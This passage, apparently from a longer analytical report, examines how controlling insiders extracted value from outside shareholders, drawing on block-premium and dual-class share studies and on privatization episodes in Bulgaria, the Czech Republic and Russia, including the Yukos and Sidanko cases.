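The Brazilian average implies that outside owners lost about 39 percent, and the most expensive Brazilian sale implies a loss of about 75 percent. So no sale in the sample implies a near-total loss, at least if the insiders wasted little of what they took. But the sample has no sales from Russia or Bulgaria, and only six from the Czech Republic, where 82 percent of the deals that otherwise qualified did not disclose their terms, compared with 33 percent across all countries. In Malaysia, Dyck and Zingales found eight of the undisclosed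 prices in the local press, and control had been worth slightly less in those deals than in the rest. But Malaysia had an active business press, so its missing deals may not resemble the Czech ones.

Dyck and Zingales also tested whether the premiums reflect what buyers expect to take. If they do, a foreign buyer used to strict rules at home should pay less for control than one used to lax rules. They found that the value of control was 2.6 percentage points lower for each point by which the buyer's country outscored the target's on a six-point index of shareholder rights. This also means that firms from badly governed countries can outbid firms from well-governed ones, much as dishonest buyers outbid honest ones in the diversion model.

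### Tax offices and newspapers

The working paper then examines how the value of control varies with national institutions, adjusting for differences between the deals. The table shows, for each measure, how many percentage points lower the value of control was in a country that scored one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Reduction in the value of control |
|---|---|
| Tax compliance | 10.7 points |
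| Accounting standards | 8.0 points |
| Law enforcement | 6.8 points |
| Newspaper circulation | 5.8 points |
| Effectiveness of competition law | 5.5 points |
| Shareholder rights | 3.8 points |

Neither violent crime, which roughly measures moral norms, nor the legal protection of employees made a significant difference. When Dyck and Zingales tested the significant measures together, only tax compliance and newspaper circulation remained significant. After allowing for those two, they found no advantage for countries with English common law. They warn against relying too much on the joint test, since it covers only 39 countries and those with good tax offices tend to have good courts too. Newspaper circulation may also partly reflect differences in education.

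Each result has a plausible explanation. Tax inspectors who look for hidden profit also help outside owners. *The Value of Control*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, says a government may prosecute even when the case costs more than it recovers, because the example deters other companies. A small shareholder has no such reason to sue. Newspapers can embarrass insiders whom the law doesn't reach. The American shareholder activist Robert Monks lost a fight for votes at the retailer Sears, then bought a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that called its directors "non-performing assets". The directors later adopted all the changes he had proposed.

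### The price of a vote

A second way to price control is to compare share prices in firms with two classes of shares. If both classes pay the same dividend but only one carries a vote, the difference in their prices is the price of a vote. A vote has value even to small shareholders who will never run the firm, because someone fighting for control might one day pay extra for it.

Suppose a firm has 50 million voting shares that trade at $12 and 50 million nonvoting shares that trade at $10. The $2 difference is the price of a vote, so half of the votes are worth $50 million, or 4.5 percent of the firm's $1.1 billion market value. But if shareholders see only a one in five chance of a fight for control, they pay $2 because they expect a vote to be worth about $10 if the fight happens. Half of the votes would then be worth $250 million, or 23 percent of the firm's market value. The estimate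 depends heavily on how likely the researcher thinks a fight for control is.

Nenova (2003), in *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, adjusts for this likelihood, for the cost of holding a large block, and for differences between share classes in dividends and ease of trading. Her sample covers 661 firms with two share classes across 18 countries in 1997. The votes in a controlling block were worth close to half the firm's market value in South Korea and close to nothing in Finland. She treats these figures as a lower bound on private benefits. Law enforcement, investor protection, takeover rules and related features of law and company charters explained 68 percent of the variation between countries.

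Dyck and Zingales compared their results with an earlier draft of Nenova's. The estimates were very close for the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and the overall correlation was 0.59. For Australia, however, she put the value of control at 23 percent and they put it at 2 percent. The few Australian firms with two traded share classes, only 1 percent of those listed, are probably not typical, because firms are more likely to create nonvoting shares where control is valuable to insiders.

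This doesn't explain Brazil, where 59 percent of firms had two classes of shares and Nenova's draft figure of 23 percent was far below their 65 percent. One very expensive sale raised the Brazilian average a lot. Votes may also trade cheaply because an insider already holds a secure majority and nobody expects a fight for control. If so, the voting premium is least informative about the insiders who are hardest to remove.

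Some estimates of the value of a vote are negative, which Bigelli and Croci take as a sign that the measure is faulty, because a shareholder can always choose not to vote. Nonvoting shares sometimes pay a higher dividend, which raises their price, so the price difference between voting and nonvoting shares understates the value of a vote. In Italian data, Bigelli puts the average value of a vote at about 46 percent with a corrected measure, compared with 20 percent using the simple price difference and 1 percent using Nenova's method. Nenova's figure may be lower partly because it is the value of the controlling votes divided by the value of the whole firm.

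### Estimates from later years

Control seems to have become less valuable to insiders. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, studied block premiums from 1999 to 2007 and found that private benefits fell significantly. Investor protection still affected the size of these benefits, but they found only weak evidence that the benefits fell at different rates in countries with strong and weak protection.

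Breugem and Corvino (2021) put private benefits in Italy at 2 percent of the market value of the equity, compared with the 37 percent that Dyck and Zingales had found for the 1990s. They inferred the benefits from how large shareholders of Italian companies adjust their stakes. In their model, a shareholder has to keep a minimum stake to receive the benefits, so large blocks rarely change hands. Some of the difference may be a real decline, but the earlier figure comes from eight sales with a median of 16 percent. The two methods also measure different things, since Breugem and Corvino can include owners who didn't sell.

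### Blocks that sell at a discount

In the working paper's sample, 112 of the 412 blocks did not sell for more than the market price. This doesn't mean that their owners took nothing. Buyer and seller bargain over the price, and the result depends on what the firm is worth to each of them. Let B be private benefits and Y the value of all the shares, with subscripts b for the buyer and s for the seller. If the seller gets a fraction λ of the gains from the deal, the measured premium in dollars is

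λB_b + (1 − λ)B_s − α(1 − λ)(Y_b − Y_s)

This equals the buyer's private benefits only when the seller captures the whole gain (λ = 1). Dyck and Zingales estimate that sellers get a little under two-thirds of the gain.

Suppose a seller owns half of a badly run firm whose shares are worth $60 million in total, and takes private benefits worth $2 million. A buyer would run the firm better, raising the total value of its shares to $100 million, and would take private benefits worth $5 million. The seller's stake is therefore worth $32 million to the seller and $55 million to the buyer. If the seller gets two-thirds of the $23 million difference, the price is about $47.3 million. That is $2.7 million less than the stake's $50 million market value after the sale, so the measured value of control is −2.7 percent of the firm's total share value, even though the buyer will take private benefits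 worth 5 percent.

The seller accepts less than the market price because the shares reach that price only if the buyer takes over. Albuquerque and Schroth (2008), in *Determinants of Private Benefits of Control*, build this bargaining into their estimate, using the model in which Burkart and colleagues compared private deals with public offers. If talks fail, the buyer can make a public offer for the shares. A seller who values the firm highly enough to fight that offer can demand a premium. Otherwise, he may have to accept a discount. He does so because he knows the buyer will take less from the firm after acquiring a larger stake, which makes the shares he keeps more valuable.

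Albuquerque and Schroth found that premiums and discounts mostly occurred where the model predicted them. Earlier studies had treated discounts as low premiums, which makes private benefits look too small and often negative. Albuquerque and Schroth estimate private benefits at 2 to 4 percent of the firm's equity value. Half of the trades involved private benefits of less than 1 percent, so a minority of insiders took most of the benefits. Private benefits were larger in firms with more cash and smaller in firms with more short-term debt.

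They also estimated that each dollar of private benefits costs shareholders about two dollars of equity value. If the same ratio held for the most expensive Brazilian sale, outside owners would have lost about 86 percent rather than 75. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in Brazil, but the calculation shows how much waste, which the premium doesn't measure, can add to owners' losses. The published version of the study, *Quantifying private benefits of control from a structural model of block trades* (2010), also found that controlling shareholders created value.

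Premiums can also overstate the value of control if buyers overpay. Dyck and Zingales had rejected overpayment as an explanation because the share prices of 125 listed buyers did not fall on average when they announced a purchase. That test leaves out unlisted buyers, who paid larger premiums in Albuquerque and Schroth's data. The two researchers also found that buyers paid more than the price their model predicts, by an average of 7 percent of the firm's value.

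### Firms with nothing left to sell

A block premium reflects only what the buyer expects to take after the sale. The insider at the cement company described earlier moved the best quarry and the export contracts to his own business. If he then sells his shares, the buyer has little left to take and will pay little or no premium, even though the outside owners have already lost 84 percent.

Many insiders never sell their controlling blocks. An owner normally sells only to a buyer who values control more than he does, and an insider with his own trading company and friends in the local courts may be able to take more than any buyer could. Albuquerque and Schroth argue that, under fairly weak conditions, researchers can still use the blocks that do trade to set upper and lower limits on private benefits in firms whose blocks don't. But researchers also need a market price, and a firm whose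 insiders have taken nearly everything may not have one. In Bulgaria, hundreds of firms went at least three months without a trade before they left the stock exchange.

### The Bulgarian auctions

*How much value can blockholders tunnel?* (Atanasov, 2005) avoids some of these problems by using bids from Bulgaria's mass-privatization auctions. Investors made these bids before the new owners had taken anything and before the shares had a market price. Some bid for majority control and others for minority stakes, so their bids could be used to estimate what control was worth. Atanasov concluded that majority owners take more than 85 percent of a firm's value as private benefits when the law doesn't restrain them.

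For example, if a majority owner with 51 percent of a hypothetical $100 million firm takes $85 million in private benefits, all the shares together are worth the remaining $15 million. His stake is worth about $92.7 million, counting $7.65 million in shares and the $85 million in private benefits. The other 49 percent is worth $7.35 million. Per share, the controlling stake is worth about 12 times as much as the rest.

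Investors behaved as if they expected something like this. Institutional investors mostly bought controlling stakes or joined majority coalitions, and stakes clustered at 51 percent, just enough for control.

Still, bids were based on forecasts, and bidders may have overestimated what they could take, particularly in firms they knew little about. Managers bidding for institutional investors might also have overpaid for control if they expected to enjoy the benefits personally. Minority stakes may have attracted low bids partly because they would be hard to resell.

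Share prices after the auctions suggest a smaller loss. Atanasov found that majority-owned firms traded at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. If the discount is relative to firms without a majority owner, it understates the total loss, since investors feared tunneling at those firms too. But for a 50 percent discount to fit an 85 percent loss, those firms would have had to trade at only 30 percent of their value under honest management, which is a lot to assume. The discount may also understate the loss if shares in the firms with the worst owners traded too rarely to affect it.

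Later events bring the estimate closer to 85 percent. Atanasov and colleagues traced 822 of the privatized firms and found that 560, or 68 percent, diluted their shareholders or left the exchange between 1998 and 2003. Of the 492 firms that left, 386 went dark. If shareholders in those firms got nothing, and the other 106 firms paid the average freezeout offer of a quarter of intrinsic value, outside owners of the 492 firms lost about 95 percent of their investment, counting each firm equally. The true loss may be somewhat lower, because shareholders still legally owned their shares in the firms that went dark.

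The average loss across all 822 firms could reach 85 percent only if outside owners of the other 330 lost about 71 percent. That seems too high, since only 68 of those 330 firms diluted their shareholders. But Atanasov's estimate applies only to firms that had a majority owner at first, and some firms did not. For a majority-owned firm that left the exchange before the 2002 reform, a loss of 85 percent or more is quite plausible.

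## Czech voucher privatization and the investment funds

The Czech state sold firms to the public for vouchers in 1992–94, in a programme similar to Bulgaria's later auctions. Most Czechs who took part handed their vouchers to investment funds instead of choosing firms themselves. The funds' managers gained power over a large part of Czech industry with very little of their own money at stake.

### How the two waves worked

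The government wanted to privatize more than a thousand firms quickly, but few Czechs had capital to invest and there was no stock market to price the shares. So the government offered every adult citizen a book of 1,000 investment points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's wage. The points could only be used to buy shares in the firms on offer.

In each round, the state set a price in points for every firm's shares and people placed bids at that price. If they wanted far more shares than the state was offering, it sold none and raised the price for the next round. If they wanted fewer, they got their shares and the state offered the rest at a lower price. Yusupová points out in *Information Asymmetry, Share Mispricing and the Coordination Problem* (2006) that this let governments avoid valuing firms in money, because bidders only had to judge what one firm was worth compared with another.

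The first wave had five rounds and the second had six. Iwasaki and Kočenda (2017), in *Are some owners better than others in Czech privatized firms?*, give these figures:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 988 | 861 |
| Book value of the shares | 212.5 billion crowns | 155 billion crowns |
| Citizens taking part | 5.98 million | 6.16 million |
| Average book value per citizen | 35,535 crowns | 25,160 crowns |
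| Points given to funds | 72.2% | 63.5% |

(The state had already sold part of 185 of the second-wave firms in the first wave.)

Investment funds collected most of the voucher points, which the reformers had not planned for. According to *Investment Privatization*, 264 funds competed for points in the first wave. The best-known founder was Viktor Kožený, a young Czech émigré whose firm, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with Harvard University. The firm advertised heavily and promised savers ten times the price of their voucher book after a year and a day.

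Ten times the price was about 10,000 crowns, less than a third of the average book value that each participant received in the first wave. A fund could keep that promise if its firms turned out to be worth a third of their book value and it could find buyers for the shares. But a founder who planned to steal could promise just as much, and savers had no track record to help them tell honest founders from dishonest ones.

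The authorities came to support the funds because they feared that millions of small shareholders could not supervise managers. Parliament passed the main law on investment funds only at the end of April 1992, about two months after savers began assigning their first-wave points.

### Two layers of control

A typical fund was a company owned by its savers. A separate management company, usually owned by the fund's founder, picked the investments and voted the fund's shares in return for a fee. The savers had no practical way to control the fund, since each held a tiny stake and few could attend a meeting. They had even less influence over the firms the fund invested in.

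Fees gave managers only a weak reason to look after the assets. Suppose a fund's assets keep their value, and its manager earns 2 percent of them every year and discounts future money at 10 percent. His contract is worth 20 percent of the assets to him if he expects to hold it forever, but less than 8 percent if he expects to lose it after five years. He gains by emptying the fund whenever he can keep more, after his costs, than the contract is worth to him.

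The manager can also take value from the firms whose shares the fund holds. Suppose the fund owns 20 percent of a glassworks, and the manager arranges for the glassworks to lose 10 million crowns on a contract with his own trading company. The savers bear 2 million of the loss and the other shareholders of the glassworks bear 8 million. The manager's annual fee falls by 2 percent of the savers' loss, or 40,000 crowns.

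The law capped a fund's stake in any one company at 20 percent. Funds with the same founder could at first hold 40 percent between them, but the state later cut this limit to 20. Several managers could still join forces to control a firm, and Hanousek, Kočenda and Švejnar (2005) report in *Origin and Concentration* that many funds got round the cap through mergers. In 1995–96, during what Czechs called the "third wave" of privatization, funds and other investors swapped large blocks of shares directly, often away from the stock exchange and out of sight of outsiders. Kočenda found in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* that ownership was already quite concentrated by 1996.

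### The Finance Ministry's list

In 1997 the Czech Finance Ministry published a report that listed fifteen techniques for taking value out of funds and firms. In one, a fund sold shares at a normal price but agreed to wait for payment, in some cases for up to 30 years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 100 crowns due in 30 years are worth less than 6 crowns today. If the contract charges no interest, the fund loses 94 percent of the shares' value even if the buyer eventually pays in full. Meanwhile, the fund's accounts can show the 100 crowns owed to it in place of the shares.

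Insiders also had the fund buy shares in worthless companies. An insider could buy a dormant company for almost nothing and sell it to the fund for, say, 50 million crowns. The fund then recorded the shares at their cost of 50 million, and because the shares never traded, savers had no market price to compare with that figure.

A third method protected the directors. A board that sells a factory too cheaply risks a lawsuit for neglecting its duties. Insiders with enough votes therefore first called a shareholders' meeting and passed a resolution requiring the board to sell. The directors could then argue that they had followed the owners' instructions. A small shareholder would have had to challenge the resolution itself, preferably before the buyer resold the factory.

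Off-exchange trading made this easier. A fund could sell a block of shares to its manager's own company well below the market price, or buy a block from it well above that price, and other investors might never learn the terms.

### The Harvard funds and CS Fonds

In 1996 Kožený's funds merged with an industrial company to form Harvard Industrial Holding, which was not a fund and so no longer had to obey the limits on stakes. Money left the company's accounts for dubious investment deals, according to Radio Prague International's *Kožený sentenced to ten years in absentia*. In 2010 a Prague court sentenced Kožený to ten years and his associate Boris Vostrý to nine for fraud that had caused about 16 billion crowns of damage, roughly $600 million at mid-1990s exchange rates. The Supreme Court later rejected their appeal, which argued that their trial had been unfair, according to Radio Prague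 International's *Supreme Court confirms jail sentence for Viktor Kožený*.

Kožený was living in the Bahamas throughout, and Czech attempts to extradite him had failed. The courts didn't act until 14 years after the merger. The 16 billion crowns equal about 7.5 percent of the book value of all the shares in the first wave. Calculating the fraction of the savers' investment he took would require an estimate of what the funds would have been worth under honest management.

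CS Fonds was a smaller and cruder case. In March 1997 about 1.2 billion crowns ($40 million) disappeared from its funds after the people in charge turned shares into cash. A fund manager can sell a fund's assets in days, whereas an insider at a factory has to find a buyer for the machinery or wait for trading profits to build up.

### How much the savers lost

Black, Kraakman and Tarassova report that looting bankrupted about a quarter of the Czech investment funds. Another quarter turned themselves into unregulated holding companies, as Kožený's had done. Savers in the bankrupt funds probably lost nearly everything, while those in the holding companies still owned shares, but the managers no longer answered to a fund regulator.

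This does not show a near-total loss for Czech savers as a group. If a quarter of the funds lost everything and each fund is counted equally, the rest would have had to lose about 87 percent on average for the overall loss to reach 90 percent, and nobody has shown that they did. Counting funds equally may also mislead, because a few large ones held a big share of the voucher points.

Savers had paid so little that many could lose most of the value of their holdings and still get back at least what they had put in. Someone who paid 1,000 crowns for a claim that would have been worth 15,000 under honest management, then sold it for 3,000, tripled their money even though insiders had taken 80 percent of the claim's value. This may help explain why the scheme stayed popular for as long as it did.

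### Loans that nobody expected to repay

Some of the money came from banks. In *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001) looked for asset stripping and the kind of looting that Akerlof and Romer had described. The 2002 version compared firms from 1993 to 1996 by type of owner, including the government, banks, other financial institutions and foreign investors. It measured performance by sales or output and by efficiency.

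Cull and colleagues found evidence of both. Larger privatized companies had privileged access to credit from state-controlled banks, which had little reason to make them repay. The losses could therefore exceed anything the savers had owned, as they did at the American thrifts. For the same reason, better rules for shareholders would not have been enough without stricter lending.

Aussenegg and Jelic's study of 154 privatized companies in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic fits this account. The Czech firms, which had gone through mass privatization, were less profitable and kept much higher bank debts than firms that governments had sold one at a time. But the two groups were in different countries, so differences in banking or economic policy could explain some of the gap.

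### Did fast privatization pay off anyway?

The case for vouchers was partly political. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Voucher privatization*, drew on the Czech and Russian schemes to argue that politics largely dictates the choice of mass privatization, but that a politically feasible programme can also be made efficient. Selling state firms one by one would have taken years, during which managers with no attentive owner over them could have stripped the firms too.

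Some evidence favours fast privatization. Yusupová cites a 2004 study in which Bennett and colleagues found that mass privatization was the only method with a significantly positive effect on economic growth. Hanousek and colleagues, however, note that several of the fastest privatizers, including the Czech Republic, shrank or grew slowly after privatizing in the 1990s, while slow ones such as Poland and Slovenia grew fast. In both comparisons, the effect of the privatization method is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the countries.

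Studies of individual firms show more clearly which owners did well. Hanousek and colleagues followed between 1,371 and 1,540 medium and large Czech firms from 1996 to 1999, depending on the measure. Sales grew faster where a foreign industrial company held a majority. Concentrated domestic owners, including investment funds, cut jobs, which is a kind of restructuring, and concentrated ownership also improved some other measures. But many types of private owner did no better than the state.

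*Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization*, by Kocenda and Svejnar, found that domestic private owners reduced labour costs and sales without increasing profit. The savings may have gone to insiders, or these firms may have been in decline and had to shrink.

The data from 1996 to 1999 probably miss the worst cases. Much of the stripping took place earlier, and Hanousek and colleagues excluded firms that had substantially reduced their assets, to remove extreme values from the data. This is a normal statistical precaution, but here it would also exclude firms that insiders had stripped.

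In *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders*, Bena and Hanousek studied dividends, the one payment that insiders must share with all shareholders. They found that firms with a majority owner aimed to pay out a low share of their profits. They interpret this as a sign that large shareholders were taking money in other ways, though a majority owner might also keep profits in the firm to invest them.

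Iwasaki and Kočenda combined 1,171 estimates from 34 studies of privatized Czech firms. They found that foreign owners had a strong positive effect on performance, while domestic private owners did no better than the state. They also found signs that some kinds of results were more likely to be published than others, so the true effect of many types of owner remains unknown. The firms that foreigners bought did gain, but they may have been better to begin with.

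### Poland wrote the rules first

Advisers to Poland's Solidarity movement had proposed vouchers in 1988, before anyone else in the region tried them, but Poland started its own scheme only in 1995. It created 15 funds, hired their managers and assigned the firms to the funds. Czech funds had chosen their own firms and competed for savers' points.

By then Poland had had a securities commission for four years. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares Poland with the Czech Republic because their courts were similar in quality but their regulation of financial markets was very different. Polish law required companies to disclose a great deal and gave the commission the power to punish those that didn't. In Prague, the Finance Ministry supervised the market until an independent commission opened in 1998. New companies raised money by selling shares in Warsaw,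 but hardly any did so in Prague.

Their explanation is that a specialised regulator has more reason to investigate than a judge does. Proving a theft takes a lot of work, and an overworked judge gains little by doing it, while a regulator can build a career on it. The legal scholar John Coffee also attributes the difference mainly to securities regulation, since both countries belong to the civil law tradition.

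The comparison is imperfect because the Czech state put more than a thousand firms on the market at once, whether or not they needed outside investors, while Warsaw admitted companies gradually. Some of Warsaw's success may therefore reflect better companies rather than better rules. The World Bank later concluded that its faith in vouchers had been misplaced or at least overdone, and that it should have sought both concentrated owners and stricter regulation earlier.

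*The Failings of Legal Centralism for Helping Stock Markets in Transition* takes a more sceptical view, arguing that the Czech government added regulation after the scandals and still failed to win investors' confidence. It says that rules requiring companies to maximise shareholder value force officials to judge business decisions they are poorly placed to judge. This objection is fair for broad duties but much weaker for disclosure rules, which only require an insider to report what he sold, to whom and for how much. By 1998 insiders had already emptied many of the funds, so the new commission's poor start is weak evidence about what the same rules would have achieved in 1992.

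## Russia's loans-for-shares sales and the stripping of the oil companies

Russia also privatized with vouchers, which the government gave citizens from 1992 to 1994 to exchange for shares. But a large part of the shares went to managers and workers, because the government let them buy shares in their own firm cheaply, often a majority. At the prices bidders paid in the voucher auctions, the whole Russian stock market was worth less than $12 billion, according to *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000).

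Gazprom ran its own voucher auctions, and about 59 percent of its shares went for vouchers (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*). Workers received 15 percent. Another 10 percent went to Gazprom itself, which later sold those shares very cheaply to firms that mostly belonged to relatives and associates of its top executives.

### Loans that the government never repaid

Vouchers brought in almost no money, and by 1995 the government badly needed some. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization that year but had raised only $36 million by September. Parliament had also banned sales of the state's shares in oil companies.

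The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way around the ban. Businessmen would lend money to the government, which would pledge shares in large companies as collateral and let the lenders manage them. If the government hadn't repaid a loan by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million against shares in 12 companies. It repaid none of the loans, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

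The timing also suited President Boris Yeltsin, who faced an election in June 1996 that many expected the Communists to win. The lenders would get the shares only after the vote, and a Communist president would probably have cancelled the deals. It is less clear why the government didn't repay the loans by the deadline once Yeltsin had won, since it could then have resold some of the shares for more. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin's allies were too busy getting him through heart surgery to confront the lenders.

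### How the organizers kept rivals out

The government let banks that wanted the shares run much of the auction process. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, organized the auction for 45 percent of Yukos, the country's second-largest oil producer. A company called Laguna won with a loan of $159 million. Menatep and two other banks had guaranteed its bid. The same three banks also backed the only rival, which offered $150.1 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*.

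Three other banks had jointly offered $350 million for the Yukos stake. Menatep turned them down, reportedly because they had used government securities as their deposit. Potanin's Uneximbank rejected an outside bid from Rossiisky Kredit for the oil company Sidanko, saying Rossiisky Kredit hadn't paid the deposit. Rossiisky Kredit told reporters that Uneximbank was trying to remove a competitor (*Banks Battle Over Auctions*, The Moscow Times). A company close to Uneximbank then won 51 percent of Sidanko for $130 million.

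At Sibneft, another oil company, the rules barred foreigners from bidding, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note*. The organizers rejected one Russian rival on a technicality, which left two linked bids, both just above the minimum. The stake went to the businessman Boris Berezovsky and his partners. Surgutneftegaz held its auction in the Siberian town of Surgut, whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

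Some of these objections to rival bids may have been genuine. Treisman notes that it wasn't always clear whether the excluded bidders had the cash they promised. But the bank that judged a rival's deposit often stood to gain by rejecting it.

### Were the shares cheap?

Treisman compares what the state received for the shares with their price on the Russian stock market in October 1995. The comparison excludes Sidanko because its shares had no market price.

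| Company | Stake | Received by the state | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | $159.8 million | $290.5 million | 45% |
| Sibneft | 51% | $107.3 million | $128.1 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $230.2 million | $263.6 million | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | $88.3 million | $288.3 million | 69% |
| LUKoil | 5% | $41.0 million | $383.0 million | 89% |

The outside businessmen, who became known as oligarchs, won the first three. Treisman argues that their discounts were not unusual, because governments in ten other emerging markets had sold shares at an average of 34 percent below market price. The buyers also took large risks. Khodorkovsky said Yukos owed $3 billion when he bought into it. The investor George Soros reportedly bet one of Berezovsky's associates a hundred to one that the Communists would win and cancel the auctions.

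The risks had already lowered the market price, so they don't explain a further discount. The 34 percent average is also a poor comparison, because governments discount share offerings to attract enough buyers, but these organizers were turning buyers away. The rejected $350 million bid for Yukos was 20 percent above the stake's market value and more than twice what the state received.

The market price also leaves out the value of control. In Dyck and Zingales's data, control of a Brazilian firm was worth 65 percent of its equity on average. If the same was true of Sibneft, the 51 percent stake was worth about $291 million, and the state received 63 percent less than that.

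The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who were buying shares in their own companies. But at Surgutneftegaz, the buyer also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax arrears. Since the buyer would own 40 percent of the company, it would recover 40 percent of that payment's value through its shares, making the net extra cost about $136 million. Including this cost reduces the discount from 69 to 22 percent.

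By these figures, the state lost perhaps half of what it could have got for the Yukos and Sibneft stakes. The near-total losses came later and fell mainly on other shareholders.

### Yukos and its subsidiaries

Yukos was a holding company with controlling stakes in several oil production companies, and workers and outside investors owned the rest of those companies' shares. Menatep soon owned nearly all of Yukos itself. It had bought another large stake at a separate tender, and in late 1996 it organized the sale of the pledged shares, which fetched $160 million. A Menatep executive said the state had only 0.1 percent of Yukos left, according to The Moscow Times' *Managed Yukos Sale Fetches $160M*.

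Yukos itself now had few outside owners to take from, but its subsidiaries still had many.

The most detailed account of what followed is a 1999 working paper by Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, an early version of their study of the controller's dilemma. They had advised minority shareholders, so they were not neutral. But they had also favoured rapid mass privatization, as they admit in the published article, which blames Russia for selling its largest enterprises "cheaply to crooks". The figures below for Yukos, its subsidiaries and Sibneft come from the working paper unless another source is named.

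Yukos bought oil from its subsidiaries for about $7.50 a barrel. It reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel for 1996, about $4 less than world prices implied. If both figures describe the same period, the subsidiaries were losing roughly $5 on every barrel. Yukos kept $1.10 of that, and the other $4 went elsewhere, perhaps to trading companies that resold the oil. The subsidiaries still had to cover production costs. A minority shareholder in Tomskneft, one of the subsidiaries, complained that Tomskneft was also left with the tax debts.

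In early 1999 Yukos called shareholder meetings at three subsidiaries to approve huge issues of new shares. The day before the meetings, a judge barred the minority shareholders from voting. He reasoned that because they all planned to vote the same way, they were acting together and had broken competition law by not registering as a group. Nobody had invited them to the hearing. They persuaded another judge to let them vote at one of the meetings, but the people running it ignored his ruling, according to Fox and Heller. According to an account from Columbia Business School, Yukos also moved meetings at the last minute to places 300 miles away.

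The new shares equaled 194 to 243 percent of those already outstanding. As calculated earlier, issues of that size can cost outside owners 65 to 70 percent of their investment. Yukos also offered to buy out the remaining outside owners at a price equivalent to $0.0025 per barrel of the subsidiaries' oil reserves, or $2.5 million for a field with a billion barrels.

Shares in the subsidiaries lost 98 to 99 percent of their market value. Dilution alone can't explain a fall that large. Cheap oil sales, the 1998 crash and fear of further theft could all have contributed.

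Khodorkovsky, however, said he was a victim of greenmail, in which a shareholder obstructs a company until it buys him out at an inflated price. He accused the American investor Kenneth Dart, who owned about 12 percent of the three subsidiaries, of blocking their restructuring. The president of Dart's management company said that 51 percent of a Russian company gave its owner "a license to steal from the remaining 49%".

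Dart may well have been holding out for a high price, but Yukos could have responded with an independent valuation. A dispute with one investor also doesn't explain why the other minority shareholders lost their votes or received such a low offer. Yukos eventually settled with Dart, who presumably did better than shareholders who had sold at the market price.

### Bank Menatep and the shares of Yukos itself

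Shares in Yukos fell from $6.00 to $0.06, partly because its controlling insiders were by then taking value from lenders too. Bank Menatep failed after the Russian government devalued the rouble and defaulted on its bonds in August 1998. According to Black and colleagues, Khodorkovsky moved the bank's good assets to a new one, Menatep St. Petersburg, and left depositors and creditors with what remained. A truck carrying many of the old bank's records ended up in a river, which made the transfers much harder to trace.

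Many Russian banks failed that month, so Menatep might have become insolvent even if nobody had taken anything. In that case the transfer of good assets didn't cause the failure, but it still reduced what creditors could recover. Unlike the American thrifts described earlier, Menatep had no government guarantee to repay its foreign lenders. Treisman confirms that the oligarchs defaulted on loans to Western banks after the crisis.

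In 1999 Yukos also quietly moved most of its two most valuable oil producers to offshore companies, according to press reports cited by Fox and Heller. If Yukos no longer owned the subsidiaries, its shareholders and creditors could not count on the subsidiaries' oil. The transfer therefore also threatened the other holders of Yukos shares, who would have benefited if the subsidiaries' profits had been diverted to Yukos.

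### Sibneft and Sidanko

Sibneft's main production subsidiary, Noyabrskneftegaz, also had outside shareholders. After Berezovsky's group took over Sibneft, the subsidiary still had its oil fields, but its reported profit fell from $600 million to zero, so its shareholders had no profit to share.

Some of the drop may have had other causes. One of Sibneft's subsidiaries owed $2 billion in 1996, according to a Russian press report that Treisman cites. If that subsidiary was Noyabrskneftegaz, interest at 15 percent a year would have cost it $300 million, or half of the missing profit. Russian companies also hid profits from the tax office, so a reported profit of zero doesn't prove that the company earned nothing, though outside owners couldn't collect dividends from hidden profits.

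In late 1997, Sidanko's insiders had the company offer them alone, for a nominal price, bonds that they could convert into shares. The conversion would have cut everyone else's stake to a third of its former size and brought the company no significant new assets. After a lot of bad press, the Russian securities commission blocked the issue in early 1998, and the insiders agreed to negotiate. Fox and Heller, who had been consultants to some of the minority shareholders in the dispute, call this the first intervention of its kind in the commission's history.

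British Petroleum (BP) had meanwhile paid $500 million for 10 percent of Sidanko, about 20 times as much per share as the state had received at the auction. By the end of 1999 that stake was apparently worthless, because Sidanko had gone bankrupt even though its oil assets were still valuable. Fox and Heller call the bankruptcy fake and blame Sidanko's insiders, but an article they cite reports that regional governments and creditors had sued to put its subsidiaries into bankruptcy over unpaid taxes and energy bills. The debts may have been real even if some of the creditors mainly wanted the oil. Either way, blocking the dilution had preserved BP's percentage stake but had not protected Sidanko's assets.

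### How much of the fall was theft?

Share prices collapsed across Russia, so Yukos's fall has to be compared with falls elsewhere. Between October 1997 and early 1999, the combined market value of three other large holdings (Sidanko, the telephone company Svyazinvest and Norilsk Nickel) dropped from about $31 billion to $3.8 billion, or 88 percent. If Yukos had fallen by the same percentage, a $6.00 share would have been worth about 74 cents. It was trading at 6 cents, 92 percent less. By the same calculation, shares in the Yukos subsidiaries were worth 84 to 92 percent less than if they had fallen only as much as the other holdings.

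This comparison is rough. It understates what insiders took if the other three companies also had dishonest insiders, as Sidanko did, and overstates it if the low oil price of 1998 hurt Yukos more than it hurt a telephone company.

The measured loss also depends on the starting date. Treisman's figures value all of Yukos at $646 million in October 1995 and $235 million at the end of 1999, a fall of only 64 percent. The $6.00 price must therefore come from the boom in between. Someone who bought at the height of the boom lost nearly everything, but the end of the boom caused part of that loss.

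Much larger gaps appear when Russian companies are compared with Western ones. Black and colleagues asked what 17 large Russian companies would be worth if investors priced them like similar Western companies.

| Comparison | Lower value | Higher value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 large companies: market value and value at Western multiples | $20.8 billion | $2,754 billion | 99.2% |
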